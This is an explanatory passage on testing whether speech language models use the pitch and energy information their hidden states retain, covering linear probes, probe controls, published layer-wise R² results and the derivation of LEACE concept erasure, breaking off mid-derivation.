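# Testing whether a neural network uses the information it retains: linear probes and concept erasure with LEACE

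## Retained information and used information in a speech model

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers, each of which computes vectors of numbers called hidden states. To find out what information the hidden states hold, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that takes the hidden states as fixed and predicts some feature of the input, such as the tense of a sentence or the pitch of a voice. If the probe succeeds, the feature can be read from the hidden states, but the network's output may not depend on it. To test whether it does, researchers erase the feature from the hidden states while the network runs and compare the output with that of the unmodified network. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is one method of erasing a feature.

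Speech language models, which take in audio and answer in text, are well suited to applying the two methods together. Much of the interest in these models comes from the hope that their answers will reflect more of a recording than its words. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) probed two of them, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, for the pitch and energy of the voice, then erased both features to see how this affected the answers.

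### From audio to hidden states

The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design. A speech encoder converts the waveform into a sequence of vectors. A connector (called a "modality adapter" in the survey and a "projector" in other papers) changes the size of those vectors, and often shortens the sequence, so that a text language model can accept them. The language model's layers receive the audio vectors joined to the vectors of a text prompt, and produce the answer one word piece at a time. Developers often freeze the pretrained encoder and language model and train only the connector, as *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) describes.

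Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* that Qwen2-Audio's encoder started from the weights of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, and that a pooling step leaves one vector for about every 40 milliseconds of sound. A three-second sentence therefore becomes about 75 vectors. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, describe the connector as a single linear map that widens each vector from 1,280 numbers to 4,096. Every layer of the language model then computes a new vector, called a hidden state, for each of the 75 positions. Billa attributes some of Qwen2-Audio's behaviour to cross-attention between the encoder and the language model, but Chu and colleagues mention no such component in describing the architecture.

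Ultravox has the same arrangement, with a Whisper encoder and, in the version Billa tested, Llama 3.1 8B as the language model. Probes and erasers also work on models without a separate encoder, since they need only the vectors. Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, probed Gemma-4-12B, which cuts the raw waveform into 40-millisecond slices and maps each one straight into the language model with a linear projection.

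### Pitch, energy and prosody

The vocal folds vibrate during voiced sounds, which include all English vowels and some consonants, such as *b* and *z*. The rate of vibration is the fundamental frequency, or F0. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) count ten repetitions of the wave in 38.75 milliseconds of a recorded vowel, which gives an F0 of about 258 hertz (cycles per second). Pitch is strictly what a listener perceives, but speech engineers also use the word for F0. Sounds such as *s* and *p* are made without this vibration and have no F0, so only some of the short frames into which researchers cut a recording have a pitch.

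Energy is the strength of the signal within a frame, and a listener perceives it, roughly, as loudness. The usual measure squares each of the frame's N samples, averages the squares and takes the root:

RMS = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²) / N)

Researchers often take the logarithm of the result.

Prosody is the pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality with which words are spoken. A rise in pitch at the end of "You know what I mean" makes it a question, and a fall makes it a statement. Pitch and energy are the easiest parts of prosody to measure, but a model with both erased could still pick up a drawl or a long pause.

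### The same words, said two ways

A speaker records the sentence "That was a wonderful speech" twice, first sincerely and then sarcastically. The transcripts are identical, so a cascade, in which a speech recogniser passes its transcript to a text language model, has no basis for treating the recordings differently. A speech language model might have one. Arora and colleagues give detecting sarcasm as an example of a task that often requires prosodic information missing from the words.

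Suppose a probe can still predict pitch from a late layer of the model. In Qwen2-Audio, for example, a linear regression predicted pitch with an R² of 0.48 at the last layer Billa probed. (R² is the share of a feature's variance that the regression predicts. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.) Some trace of the difference between the two readings has then probably passed through nearly the whole network, but the model may still answer both times that the speaker enjoyed the speech.

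A feature is *retained* at a layer if a stated kind of probe can read it from the hidden states there. A feature is *used* on a stated task if changing it inside the network, with everything else held fixed, changes the output. The kind of probe must be stated because a linear probe can miss a feature that a more flexible probe would find. The task must be stated because pitch could affect a model's answers about emotion without affecting its answers about the topic of a news story. A model can also use a feature badly. For example, a model that labelled every high voice sarcastic would be using pitch but would often be wrong.

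### Why retention does not imply use

A toy network illustrates how a model can retain information without using it. Its hidden state is a pair of numbers, h = (w, p), where w summarises the words and p is the pitch, and its remaining layers compute the answer from w + 0·p. A linear probe that reads out p predicts pitch perfectly, with an R² of 1, but replacing p with any other value does not change the answer. The probe is a separate function that a researcher attaches to the hidden states, so its weights do not indicate how much weight the network's later layers put on p.

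Training can easily leave a real network with information it doesn't use. Optimisation changes weights according to their effect on the training loss, so an unused feature can stay if it doesn't increase the loss. Each transformer layer also adds its output to the vector it receives, so earlier content remains unless a layer cancels it.

Ultravox is an example of a speech model whose training does not encourage it to use pitch. Fixie.ai's *Model Card for Ultravox*, for the v0.6 series, states that the company froze the language model and trained the other parts so that the system's output scores would match those of the text-based language model. The text model receives only words, so the training target is the same for a sincere and a sarcastic reading of the same words. An answer that varied with pitch would, if anything, fit the target worse. But the objective does not penalize pitch information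 that remains in the hidden states without affecting the answer. The v0.7 series uses the same training method, according to its own *Model Card for Ultravox*.

Even an ordinary language model can retain pitch information where it cannot use it. When a written question follows the audio, the model predicts the first word of its answer from the final layer's vector at the end of the prompt. No later computation uses the final layer's vectors at the audio positions. Rahul and colleagues could still predict the logarithm of F0 from those vectors in Gemma-4-12B, with an R² of 0.24. They present their results as a map of what is readable and leave open whether the model uses this information.

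A model's behaviour can also show a gap between the information it retains and the information it uses. Koduru and colleagues took recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered. They trained linear probes to identify the style and tested them on speakers who were not in the training data. They also asked each model to describe the speaker's tone and sorted the replies into categories. Guessing would score 14.3% on either measure.

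| Model | Style probe at the final decoder layer | Tone named correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-Audio | about 78–80% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | about 74% | 53.7% |
| Chroma-4B | about 60% | 22.6% |

Speaking style is most readable in Qwen2-Audio's internal representations, but the model is the least accurate at naming it. It recognised 1.2% of the whispers, while Qwen2.5-Omni, a related model whose training also covered speech generation, recognised 93.9%. For the sentence "Go to hell!", Qwen2-Audio answered "angry" or "disgusted" in six of the seven styles.

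That is strong evidence that a probe score is a poor guide to behaviour, but weaker evidence that Qwen2-Audio makes no use of style. Its answer stayed the same across all seven readings for only about 31% of sentences, so delivery may well have changed the answer for some of the others, though not towards the right label. The recordings differ in timing and voice quality as well as pitch, so isolating any one feature requires a change inside the network, not just a comparison of recordings.

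### What must be there for a feature to be used

A speech model's output can depend on a feature, such as pitch, only if its hidden states carry that feature in some form. If two recordings that differ in pitch produced identical hidden states at every position of a layer, everything computed from that layer onwards would also be identical, so the difference in pitch could have no further effect.

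Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) write in *Amnesic Probing* that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information. This claim is too strong for a linear probe, because the later layers of a network are not linear and could use information retained in a form that the probe can't detect.

The result also depends on which layer the probe reads. In Gemma-4-12B, Rahul and colleagues found that a probe could read energy almost perfectly at layer 5 (R² = 0.94) but hardly at all at layer 48 (R² = 0.03). A feature that is missing from the last layer can still have shaped the answer. For example, an early layer could have turned loudness into a representation of the speaker as angry, and later layers could have kept that representation after the loudness itself was gone.

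### From probing to erasure

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an example of this problem from neuroscience, a 2018 study of human vision. In that study, an object's category could be decoded across much of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised the object.

In language research, several groups introduced probing between about 2016 and 2018, under names such as "auxiliary prediction tasks" and "diagnostic classification". Many of them took a high probe score as a sign that the model relied on the information. But in 2019 Hewitt and Liang showed that a probe can beat chance even when its labels are random, which raised the possibility that the probe had learned the task by itself.

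Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, then showed that the problem remains even when the information is in the network. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. These scores were within two points of those for networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%. A speech language model can inherit pitch information from a pretrained encoder in a similar way.

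Elazar and colleagues responded to the criticism with amnesic probing, which removes a feature from a model's hidden states and measures the change in the model's behaviour. They applied it to BERT, a text model that predicts words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet erasing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Erasing part of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%, so most of the drop came from losing part-of-speech information rather than from the number of directions removed. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not track how much erasing a property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

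Their eraser repeatedly trained a probe and deleted the directions it relied on, until no probe did better than always guessing the most common class. LEACE replaces this loop with a single fitted edit.

### The test in outline

Applied to pitch in a speech language model, the test runs as follows.

1. Train a linear probe for pitch at each layer and score it on recordings held out from training. A linear eraser has something to remove only where the probe beats its baseline.
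2. Fit an eraser at the chosen layers. With LEACE, the eraser is the smallest affine edit (a linear map plus a constant shift) after which no linear probe can predict pitch on the data used for fitting.
3. Run the model on a task with the eraser in place, so that later layers receive the edited hidden states. Train new probes on those states to check for leakage, meaning pitch that is still readable.
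4. Repeat the run with control edits, such as the removal of an equal number of random directions.
5. Compare the change in the answers with the change under the controls, and decide what it shows about use.

The test has to use a task where pitch can help. A model can classify news stories from their words alone, so unchanged accuracy after erasing pitch would reveal little about whether it can use prosody. Distinguishing the sincere and sarcastic readings is a better test because the words alone are not enough to tell them apart.

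The last step is the hardest. If erasing pitch lowers performance far more than the controls do, the output very likely depends on something the eraser removed. A small loss is harder to interpret, but important conclusions can depend on it. Billa concludes that "the models have the acoustic information but do not use it", partly because erasing pitch and energy lowered Ultravox's scores on emotion and sarcasm by only three to four percentage points.

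## Measuring how much pitch and energy each layer retains

Billa's evidence that speech models contain acoustic information comes from linear probes for pitch and energy. A probe's score depends on the network, but also on how the researcher measured pitch, which parts of each recording they tested and how much the voices differed, so two reasonable procedures can give quite different scores for the same model. Rahul and colleagues describe their procedure for Gemma-4-12B in unusual detail, and most of the steps below follow it.

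### Extracting pitch and energy

The labels come from the waveform. Rahul and colleagues took 4,620 sentences from TIMIT, a corpus of read English speech, and estimated F0 with pYIN, an algorithm that finds the delay at which a short frame of sound best matches itself and estimates whether the frame is voiced. They discarded the unvoiced frames. Recording their pitch as zero instead would let a pitch probe score well by detecting only voicing. If half of the frames were unvoiced and labeled zero, and the rest averaged 200 hertz with a standard deviation of 30, a probe that could only distinguish voiced from unvoiced frames would predict 0 or 200 and have an R² of 0.96.

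For energy, Rahul and colleagues used a similar filter, leaving out silence. Otherwise, much of the variance would come from the difference between speech and silence, which a probe can pick up without any finer information about loudness.

*Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* (2026) uses the logarithm of both pitch and energy. It gives two reasons for doing this with pitch: pitch spans several octaves, and people hear it on a roughly logarithmic scale. A rise from 100 to 120 hertz sounds about as large as a rise from 200 to 240. If the fit used hertz, missing the higher rise would add four times as much to the squared error, so high voices would dominate the fit.

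Researchers must also decide whether to remove each speaker's average pitch. *Kanade* (2026), a paper on converting speech into tokens, normalises log F0 within each recording because only relative pitch matters linguistically. Rahul and colleagues did not do this, so their score combines how high a voice is with how its pitch moves, and the height can easily dominate. Suppose half the speakers average 110 hertz and half average 210, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in log F0 within each group. A probe that could tell only which group a speaker belonged to would reach an R² of 0.72, with no information about whether the pitch rose or fell. Pitch movement is what matters for questions and sarcasm, so a study of those should report the normalised score as well.

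### Matching the labels to hidden states

The researcher then runs each recording through the frozen model and saves the hidden states at the audio positions. Gemma-4-12B gives 49 vectors for every 40-millisecond slice, one from the initial projection (layer 0) and one from each of its 48 layers.

Rahul and colleagues labelled each vector with the pitch of its own slice. They computed a pitch estimate every 320 samples so that one would fall at the centre of each 640-sample slice. For example, slice 10 covers samples 6,400 to 7,039, and pitch estimate 21 is centred on sample 6,720. They computed energy over the same 640 samples. They also checked that the model returned the expected number of audio vectors, since one extra vector at the start would shift every label.

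In models with a separate encoder, the match is less exact because the encoder's attention layers mix information from neighbouring slices before the language model receives it. In *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know*, Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026) gave their probe the current vector and the four before it, which together cover about 200 milliseconds.

Some studies predict one value for a whole recording. The simplest input is the average of the hidden states over time, which suits a voice's overall pitch but loses its contour. Li, Dong and Vesal (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, kept some of the contour by adding the standard deviation of the hidden states and the mean and standard deviation of their frame-to-frame changes.

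Rahul and colleagues gave the model no text, because words placed before the audio can influence the hidden states at the audio positions. But a researcher who plans to erase pitch while the model performs a task has a reason to keep the task's prompt, since the eraser will act on hidden states influenced by that prompt.

### Fitting and scoring the probe

At each layer, ridge regression finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

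Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where hᵢ is the hidden state for slice i, yᵢ is its log F0 or log energy, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The penalty is there because hidden states are long. Those of Billa's two models have about 4,096 numbers. A researcher who averaged each of 1,000 recordings into one vector and trained on 800 of them would have more weights than examples, and without the penalty the regression could fit any labels exactly, even random ones. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, chose λ by cross-validation from nine values between 0.001 and 100,000.

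The score is the R² on recordings that the probe was not trained on:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here ŷᵢ is the probe's prediction. Sharon and colleagues use the average of the training data for ȳ. R² can be negative on new recordings, which means the predictions are worse than always guessing ȳ.

The test recordings should come from speakers who are absent from the probe's training data, because otherwise a pitch probe could in effect identify the speaker and return that person's average pitch. A probe at layer 6 of Gemma-4-12B was 99.7% accurate at identifying which of the known TIMIT speakers was talking. Rahul and colleagues therefore divided the speakers into five groups and tested on each group in turn. They used the same division at every layer so that differences between layers would not come from differences in the data. Li and colleagues trained on 41 speakers and tested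 on 10.

Speakers also affect the margin of error because slices from one person resemble each other, so eighty thousand slices hold less information than the same number of independent samples. In their own tests, Sharon and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole speakers 1,000 times, which gives wider and more accurate intervals than resampling individual slices.

### Checking that the score means something

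Rahul and colleagues trained a second probe at every layer on randomly permuted labels. Its R² generally stayed a little below zero, compared with a peak of 0.93 for the real pitch labels. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geography in text models, repeats the permutation ten times and reports the share of the control's error that the probe trained on real labels eliminates.

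Testing the probe on permuted labels is necessary but not very demanding. Permuted labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new speakers, so if a probe predicts them, there is a mistake in the experiment, such as the same recordings appearing in the training and test sets. But permutation also breaks the labels' link to everything correlated with pitch, so the check can't show whether the probe detects pitch or, for example, the speaker's sex.

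Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a harder comparison. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They called the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task "selectivity". On the text model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Its extra flexibility raised the control score by more than 21 points but barely changed the real score, which is a good reason to start with a linear probe.

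Slices of audio have no vocabulary, so a speech version must group them another way. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to steps in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls gives every hidden state at a given step the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at that step. For pitch, the obvious groups are speech sounds and speakers. A researcher could assign each speech sound a random pitch and test whether the probe can learn these assignments. Shuffling the real pitch values among each speaker's slices would preserve that speaker's average pitch, so any remaining R² would come from differences in average pitch between speakers.

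Sharon and colleagues tested whether hand-built measures of pitch, energy, timing and voice quality help a detector decide when a speaker has finished, if it already receives a speech recogniser's hidden states. As a related control, they shifted each measure in time by a random amount within its recording, which preserves the speaker's typical values but breaks the alignment with the end of the turn. At the recogniser's last layer, the unshifted measures improved the detector's AUC (the chance that it ranks a turn-end frame above another frame) by 0.006. Subtracting the gain from the shifted measures left only 0.0015, so most of the tiny benefit came from who was speaking. The same shift would work on the labels of a pitch probe.

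An untrained network provides another kind of baseline. Hewitt and Liang trained a linear probe to identify parts of speech from the output of an untrained recurrent layer fed with ELMo's word vectors. The probe was 96.3% accurate, compared with 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's second trained layer. The layers differed much more in selectivity, which was 20.6 points for the untrained layer and 31.4 for the trained one.

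Sharon and colleagues predicted energy with an R² of 1.00 from the speech recogniser's input features, which measure the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands. A high energy score in an early layer may only mean that the layer passes its input along. Neither Billa nor Rahul and colleagues report a baseline from an untrained network, so their figures don't show how much of the pitch information training made readable and how much any network of the same shape would pass on. This matters less when testing whether the network uses the information, because an eraser removes both kinds.

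The last safeguard is a nonlinear probe. Sharon and colleagues ran one alongside ridge regression at four depths of their recogniser. The prosody columns below give the median R² over their 41 measures.

| Depth | Prosody, ridge | Prosody, neural network | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input features | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| First block of layers | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Third block | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
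| Final output | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.71 |

At the final output, the small neural network did worse than ridge regression. It should have done better if the recogniser stored prosody there in a nonlinear form. Widening the probe's window from 5 to 11 frames did not help either (R² fell to 0.17). Sharon and colleagues conclude that the recogniser has lost the detail. That is the most likely explanation, but the small network probably overfitted, since it scored below ridge regression, and a larger one with more data might recover some prosody.

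### Billa's results for Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox

Billa fitted ridge probes at nine layers of each model, training on 80% of 1,000 utterances and testing on the other 20%. As a control, Billa also probed Whisper, which is trained to output text. The table gives R² at five of the nine layers.

| Layer | Qwen2-Audio energy | Qwen2-Audio pitch | Ultravox energy | Ultravox pitch | Whisper energy | Whisper pitch |
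| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 24 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 31 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

The amount of energy information retained hardly changes with depth in any of the three models. The amount of pitch information falls by about a quarter in Qwen2-Audio and a sixth in Ultravox. Billa interprets this fall as a loss of finer acoustic detail while the language model builds up a representation of the text. Billa also notes that Qwen2-Audio, which loses more pitch information, agrees less often with a cascade built on the same language model, but two models are too few to establish a connection.

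Pitch also remains readable in Whisper despite training aimed at words, with a score of 0.67 at the last layer. Whisper's scores also suggest where Ultravox loses most of its pitch information. Ultravox has a Whisper encoder, yet its language model starts at only 0.37. If its encoder's output resembles that of the Whisper model Billa probed, far more readable pitch is lost between the encoder and the language model than across all the language model's layers. This is a guess, because Fixie.ai's training may have changed the encoder.

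These figures are less well controlled than those for Gemma-4-12B. Billa does not mention using different speakers in the training and test sets, leaving out unvoiced frames, taking logarithms or running a shuffled-label control. Any of the first three could change the pitch scores considerably. Billa also used synthetic voices for four of the study's six tasks, and warns that a probe may pick up artefacts of the synthesis. The comparison between layers is more reliable than the absolute scores, since the same choices presumably apply at every layer. However, scores that mostly reflect voicing or speaker identity would also look stable across layers if the model retained that information.

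### Gemma-4-12B

Rahul and colleagues found much steeper changes across layers. The R² for log F0 rose from −0.02 at layer 0 to 0.93 at layer 4, then fell to 0.46 at layer 24 and 0.24 at layer 48. The R² for log energy fell from 0.94 at layer 5 to 0.03 at layer 48.

The negative score at layer 0 illustrates the limits of a linear probe. The hidden state there is a linear projection of the 640 raw samples into 3,840 numbers, so it probably contains all the information in the samples, including their pitch. But turning a waveform upside down reverses the sign of any weighted sum of its samples without changing its pitch, so no weighted sum can track pitch. Within four layers, the network has computed a form of pitch that a linear probe can read almost perfectly. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linear accessibility" for what such probes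 measure, to distinguish it from the information present.

Rahul and colleagues advise caution about the energy result because the model normalises the audio before the projection, which may remove some information about absolute loudness. However, normalisation is unlikely to explain the decline. It happens once, before the first layer, so it would limit the score at layer 5 as much as at layer 48, and the score at layer 5 was 0.94.

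Poor fitting is a more plausible concern. The probes were trained for a fixed 1,000 steps of gradient descent rather than by solving the regression exactly, and some shuffled-label probes in the deeper layers had unstable, strongly negative scores. The paper therefore relies more on the early peaks than on individual late values. Solving the ridge regression exactly, with λ tuned at each layer, would show how much of the fall to 0.03 is real.

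Some or even all of the remaining 0.24 in the late pitch score could come from a trace of the speaker's sex in each slice, since men and women differ in average pitch. A probe given the last layer's average hidden state over the whole recording could still identify the speaker's recorded sex almost perfectly (F1 of 0.998). Shen and colleagues describe the same problem for grammar, where a probe can predict a word's category from the word's identity. Scoring log F0 after subtracting each speaker's average would show whether the probe can also predict how a speaker's pitch varies.

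### Other audio models

Li and colleagues studied whether audio models can detect pain in a voice. Their recordings came from 51 people who read neutral sentences aloud while holding a hand in very cold or warm water. They fitted ridge regressions at several depths of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio to predict the acoustic features that changed with pain, and tested them on unseen speakers. The early encoder layers gave the best scores for most features. Loudness and average pitch, which were among the strongest features, became much harder to predict from layers inside the language model.

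Average pitch could still be partly predicted from the last layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, with an R² of about 0.5. But when Li and colleagues played the model pairs of clips with an exaggerated difference in pitch, it picked the higher one only 60% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. Human listeners were always right. The variability of pitch within a recording was hard to predict from any layer, which supports the suspicion that a late layer's pitch score mainly reflects how high the voice is.

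In *VocalGrad*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) altered recorded sentences so that one property, such as volume, pitch or speaking speed, rose or fell over the clip, and trained linear probes to tell the direction. The probes received the hidden states averaged within each of 16 successive segments of the clip, so they could detect change over time. They were tested on new speakers. In the four open models probed, the direction of a volume change remained almost perfectly readable at the language model's last layer. The direction of a pitch change became less readable with depth.

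The models themselves did poorly on the task. The best average accuracy over nine properties was 51.8%, against 94.4% for people. Ryu and Yanaka then fine-tuned Kimi-Audio, and the results matched the probe results well. Training only the final output layer raised accuracy to 88.2% for volume but just 57.0% for pitch. Training adapters throughout the model raised pitch accuracy to 98.7%. The last layer evidently had usable information about changing volume that the original output layer did not use to answer, whereas for pitch the earlier layers had to change too.

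Both studies tested Kimi-Audio, but Li and colleagues found that loudness information fades inside the language model, while Ryu and Yanaka found that it survives. These results look contradictory, but the two measurements require different levels of precision. R² falls as soon as predictions become less exact, whereas a rough estimate of loudness is enough to tell whether a clip gets louder or quieter.

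A network can retain categories of sound better than fine acoustic measurements. In *Where Does the Sound Go?*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected five audio encoders to the same language model and applied the same kind of probe from the encoder to the last layer. They probed for emotions, spoken digits, environmental sounds and musical instruments, but not for pitch or energy. Probe accuracy usually rose at the connector and then mostly held up through the language model. With a Whisper encoder, a probe on the encoder's output classified musical notes with 97% accuracy, while the complete model chose the right answer from a list 14% of the time. Retraining only the output weights for the answer letters raised the complete model's accuracy by 30 to 42 percentage points on average across six tasks.

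Their connector seems to behave differently from Ultravox's. One likely reason is that they trained it on emotion recognition and sound captioning as well as transcription, which rewarded it for passing on more than the words.

Encoders on their own show a similar pattern to the language models. Roll and colleagues compared 24 of them and found that F0, intensity and related features were most readable about 22% to 23% of the way through, on average. Whisper's peak at layer 8 in Billa's table is consistent with that. According to *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026), earlier studies found pitch accents and similar features mostly in the middle layers. A language model that receives the encoder's final output therefore gets a representation in which pitch is less readable than it was in earlier layers.

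Nearly all the pitch and energy figures above come from the audio positions, but the model can move information to other positions. Ryu and Yanaka found that by about layer 5, the position from which the model predicts its answer contained information about the direction of the acoustic changes. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) reports that probes could read spoken commands, musical genres and sound categories from the positions of the written prompt, including in later layers. A low score at the audio positions of a late layer therefore does not rule out that the model has copied what it needs elsewhere.

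### What an R² of 0.3 means

The claim that Ultravox still has the speaker's pitch rests on its last pitch score, an R² of 0.31. An R² of 0.3 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 between predicted and actual values, if the predictions are well calibrated, but it reduces the typical error by only about 16%. If pitch in the test recordings had a standard deviation of five semitones (a semitone is a twelfth of an octave), always guessing the average would give a typical error of five semitones. The typical error would be 4.2 semitones with an R² of 0.3, and 1.3 with Gemma-4-12B's peak of 0.93. A probe with an R² of 0.3 would often miss the rise at the end of a question.

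But errors in single slices can cancel out over a recording if they are largely independent. Even with an R² of 0.3 on single slices, a probe's estimates from 75 slices could together give a good estimate of the speaker's average pitch, or show whether the second half of a sentence is higher than the first. If the estimates are all too high or all too low for a particular voice, averaging doesn't remove the error. A published R² alone doesn't show which kind of error a probe makes.

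R² also depends on how much the voices vary in pitch. A probe with a typical error of three semitones has an R² of 0.75 on recordings where pitch has a standard deviation of six semitones, but 0.27 where the standard deviation is 3.5. So Ultravox's 0.31 and Gemma-4-12B's 0.24 don't show which model retains more, because they come from different recordings and different treatments of pitch. Ultravox's scores of 0.83 for energy and 0.31 for pitch also don't show that energy accounts for more of its hidden states, because a decoding score measures how available a feature is, not how much of the representation it accounts for. Shen and colleagues make this point about speaker identity and speech sounds.

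Late layers retain some information about pitch. In the last layers of Qwen2-Audio, Ultravox, Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma-4-12B, probes predict pitch better than a constant guess, with R² between about 0.24 and 0.5, but less well than they do earlier in each model. The remaining information may be mostly about how high the voice is overall rather than how its pitch rises and falls. Energy is retained almost fully in Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox but nearly disappears in Gemma-4-12B, which has no separate encoder and which Rahul and colleagues tested without silent slices. Running one procedure on all three would show how much of this difference comes from the models rather than from the test procedure.

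An R² of 0.3 is enough to test whether the network uses the information, because it gives a linear eraser something to remove. The other 70% of the variance may be absent from that layer, present in a form that a linear probe can't read, or stored at other positions.

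## How LEACE removes a feature from a representation

A linear probe for pitch relies on one direction in the hidden states. Deleting that direction often fails to remove pitch, because a new probe can recover it from the remaining directions. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact condition under which every linear probe must fail, and derives the smallest affine edit that meets it. For a single feature, the edit subtracts from each number in the hidden state the part that varies linearly with the best linear probe's prediction.

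### When every linear probe fails

Let x be a hidden state and z the feature. For simplicity, suppose z has two classes: 1 for slices of audio from questions and 0 for slices from statements. Linear guardedness means that no linear predictor beats a constant guess at z under any convex loss, such as squared error or the log loss of logistic regression. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the two classes have the same mean hidden state, or equivalently, when every coordinate of x has zero covariance with z.

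If every class has the same mean hidden state, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess. Suppose each hidden state is replaced with the mean of its class. A linear probe's average output for each class stays the same, so by Jensen's inequality its average loss cannot rise. Because the classes share a mean, all the hidden states are now identical, and the probe makes the same guess for each one. The average loss of this constant guess is therefore no higher than the probe's loss on the original hidden states.

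Conversely, if the means differ, some probe can always beat a constant guess. A logistic regression that ignores x can output p, the share of slices that come from questions, for every input. The gradient of its log loss with respect to the weights is then p(1 − p)(m₀ − m₁), where m₁ is the mean hidden state for questions and m₀ the mean for statements. Because the means differ, moving the weights slightly in the direction m₁ − m₀ lowers the loss.

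The link to covariance is a short calculation, which EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a follow-up post on the method, sets out:

Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of z. It is positive whenever both classes occur, so the covariance is zero only if the two class means are equal. With more than two classes, each class gets its own variable that is 1 for its members and 0 otherwise, and the same result holds.

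### Pitch and other continuous features

Pitch has no classes whose means could be compared, but the covariance condition still works for least-squares regression. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states and s the vector of covariances between each coordinate and pitch. The least-squares probe has weights w = Σ⁻¹s (the ridge probe with no penalty), and its score on the data used to fit it is

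R² = (w·s) / Var(z) = sᵀΣ⁻¹s / Var(z)

If Σ is invertible, this is positive unless s is zero. Making the covariance zero therefore makes the R² of the best linear probe zero. Belrose and colleagues limit their result for continuous features to squared-error loss.

Zero covariance with pitch doesn't make the mean hidden state the same at every pitch. Suppose pitch is distributed symmetrically around its average and one coordinate of the hidden state holds the squared distance from that average. The coordinate has zero covariance with pitch, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, but a linear classifier could use it to separate unusually high and low voices from ordinary ones. To prevent this, a researcher can divide pitch into ten bins and erase the bins as classes, but this removes up to nine directions instead of one. The pitch scale also matters, because an eraser fitted to log F0 can leave some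 covariance with F0 in hertz.

Treating a speaker's average pitch and the rise and fall around it as one feature causes a more serious problem. Suppose a network stores the average, m, in one coordinate and the movement, d, in another, and that m accounts for 80% of the variance in pitch. The probe for pitch predicts m + d, and an eraser for that sum leaves the hidden state with the combination m − 4d. This has zero covariance with pitch, so the erasure meets its own criterion, but a new probe can use m − 4d to predict the movement with an R² of 0.8. Most of the information that distinguishes a question from a statement therefore remains.

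A researcher can fix this by erasing the speaker's average and the movement as two separate features. LEACE can erase several features at once, so the researcher can also erase energy in the same step.

### Deriving the smallest edit

An affine eraser has the form r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a constant vector. The covariance of its output with the feature is Ps, so the eraser achieves linear guardedness exactly when Ps = 0. Many matrices satisfy this, including the zero matrix, which destroys the whole hidden state. LEACE uses the one that minimises the mean squared distance between r(x) and x.

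Ordinary regression is enough to find a single feature. Let μ be the mean of the hidden state x, and let ẑ = w·(x − μ) be the probe's prediction of pitch relative to its average. The error of a least-squares prediction is uncorrelated with every coordinate of x, so each coordinate has the same covariance with ẑ as with pitch. Making each coordinate uncorrelated with ẑ is therefore enough to erase pitch.

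The closest replacement for a coordinate is what remains after regressing it on ẑ. Any other replacement that is uncorrelated with ẑ differs from this remainder by something that is also uncorrelated with ẑ, so the squared distances add up and the replacement is further away. The regression slopes are Cov(x, ẑ) / Var(ẑ). Since Cov(x, ẑ) = Σw = s and Var(ẑ) = w·Σw = w·s, the eraser is

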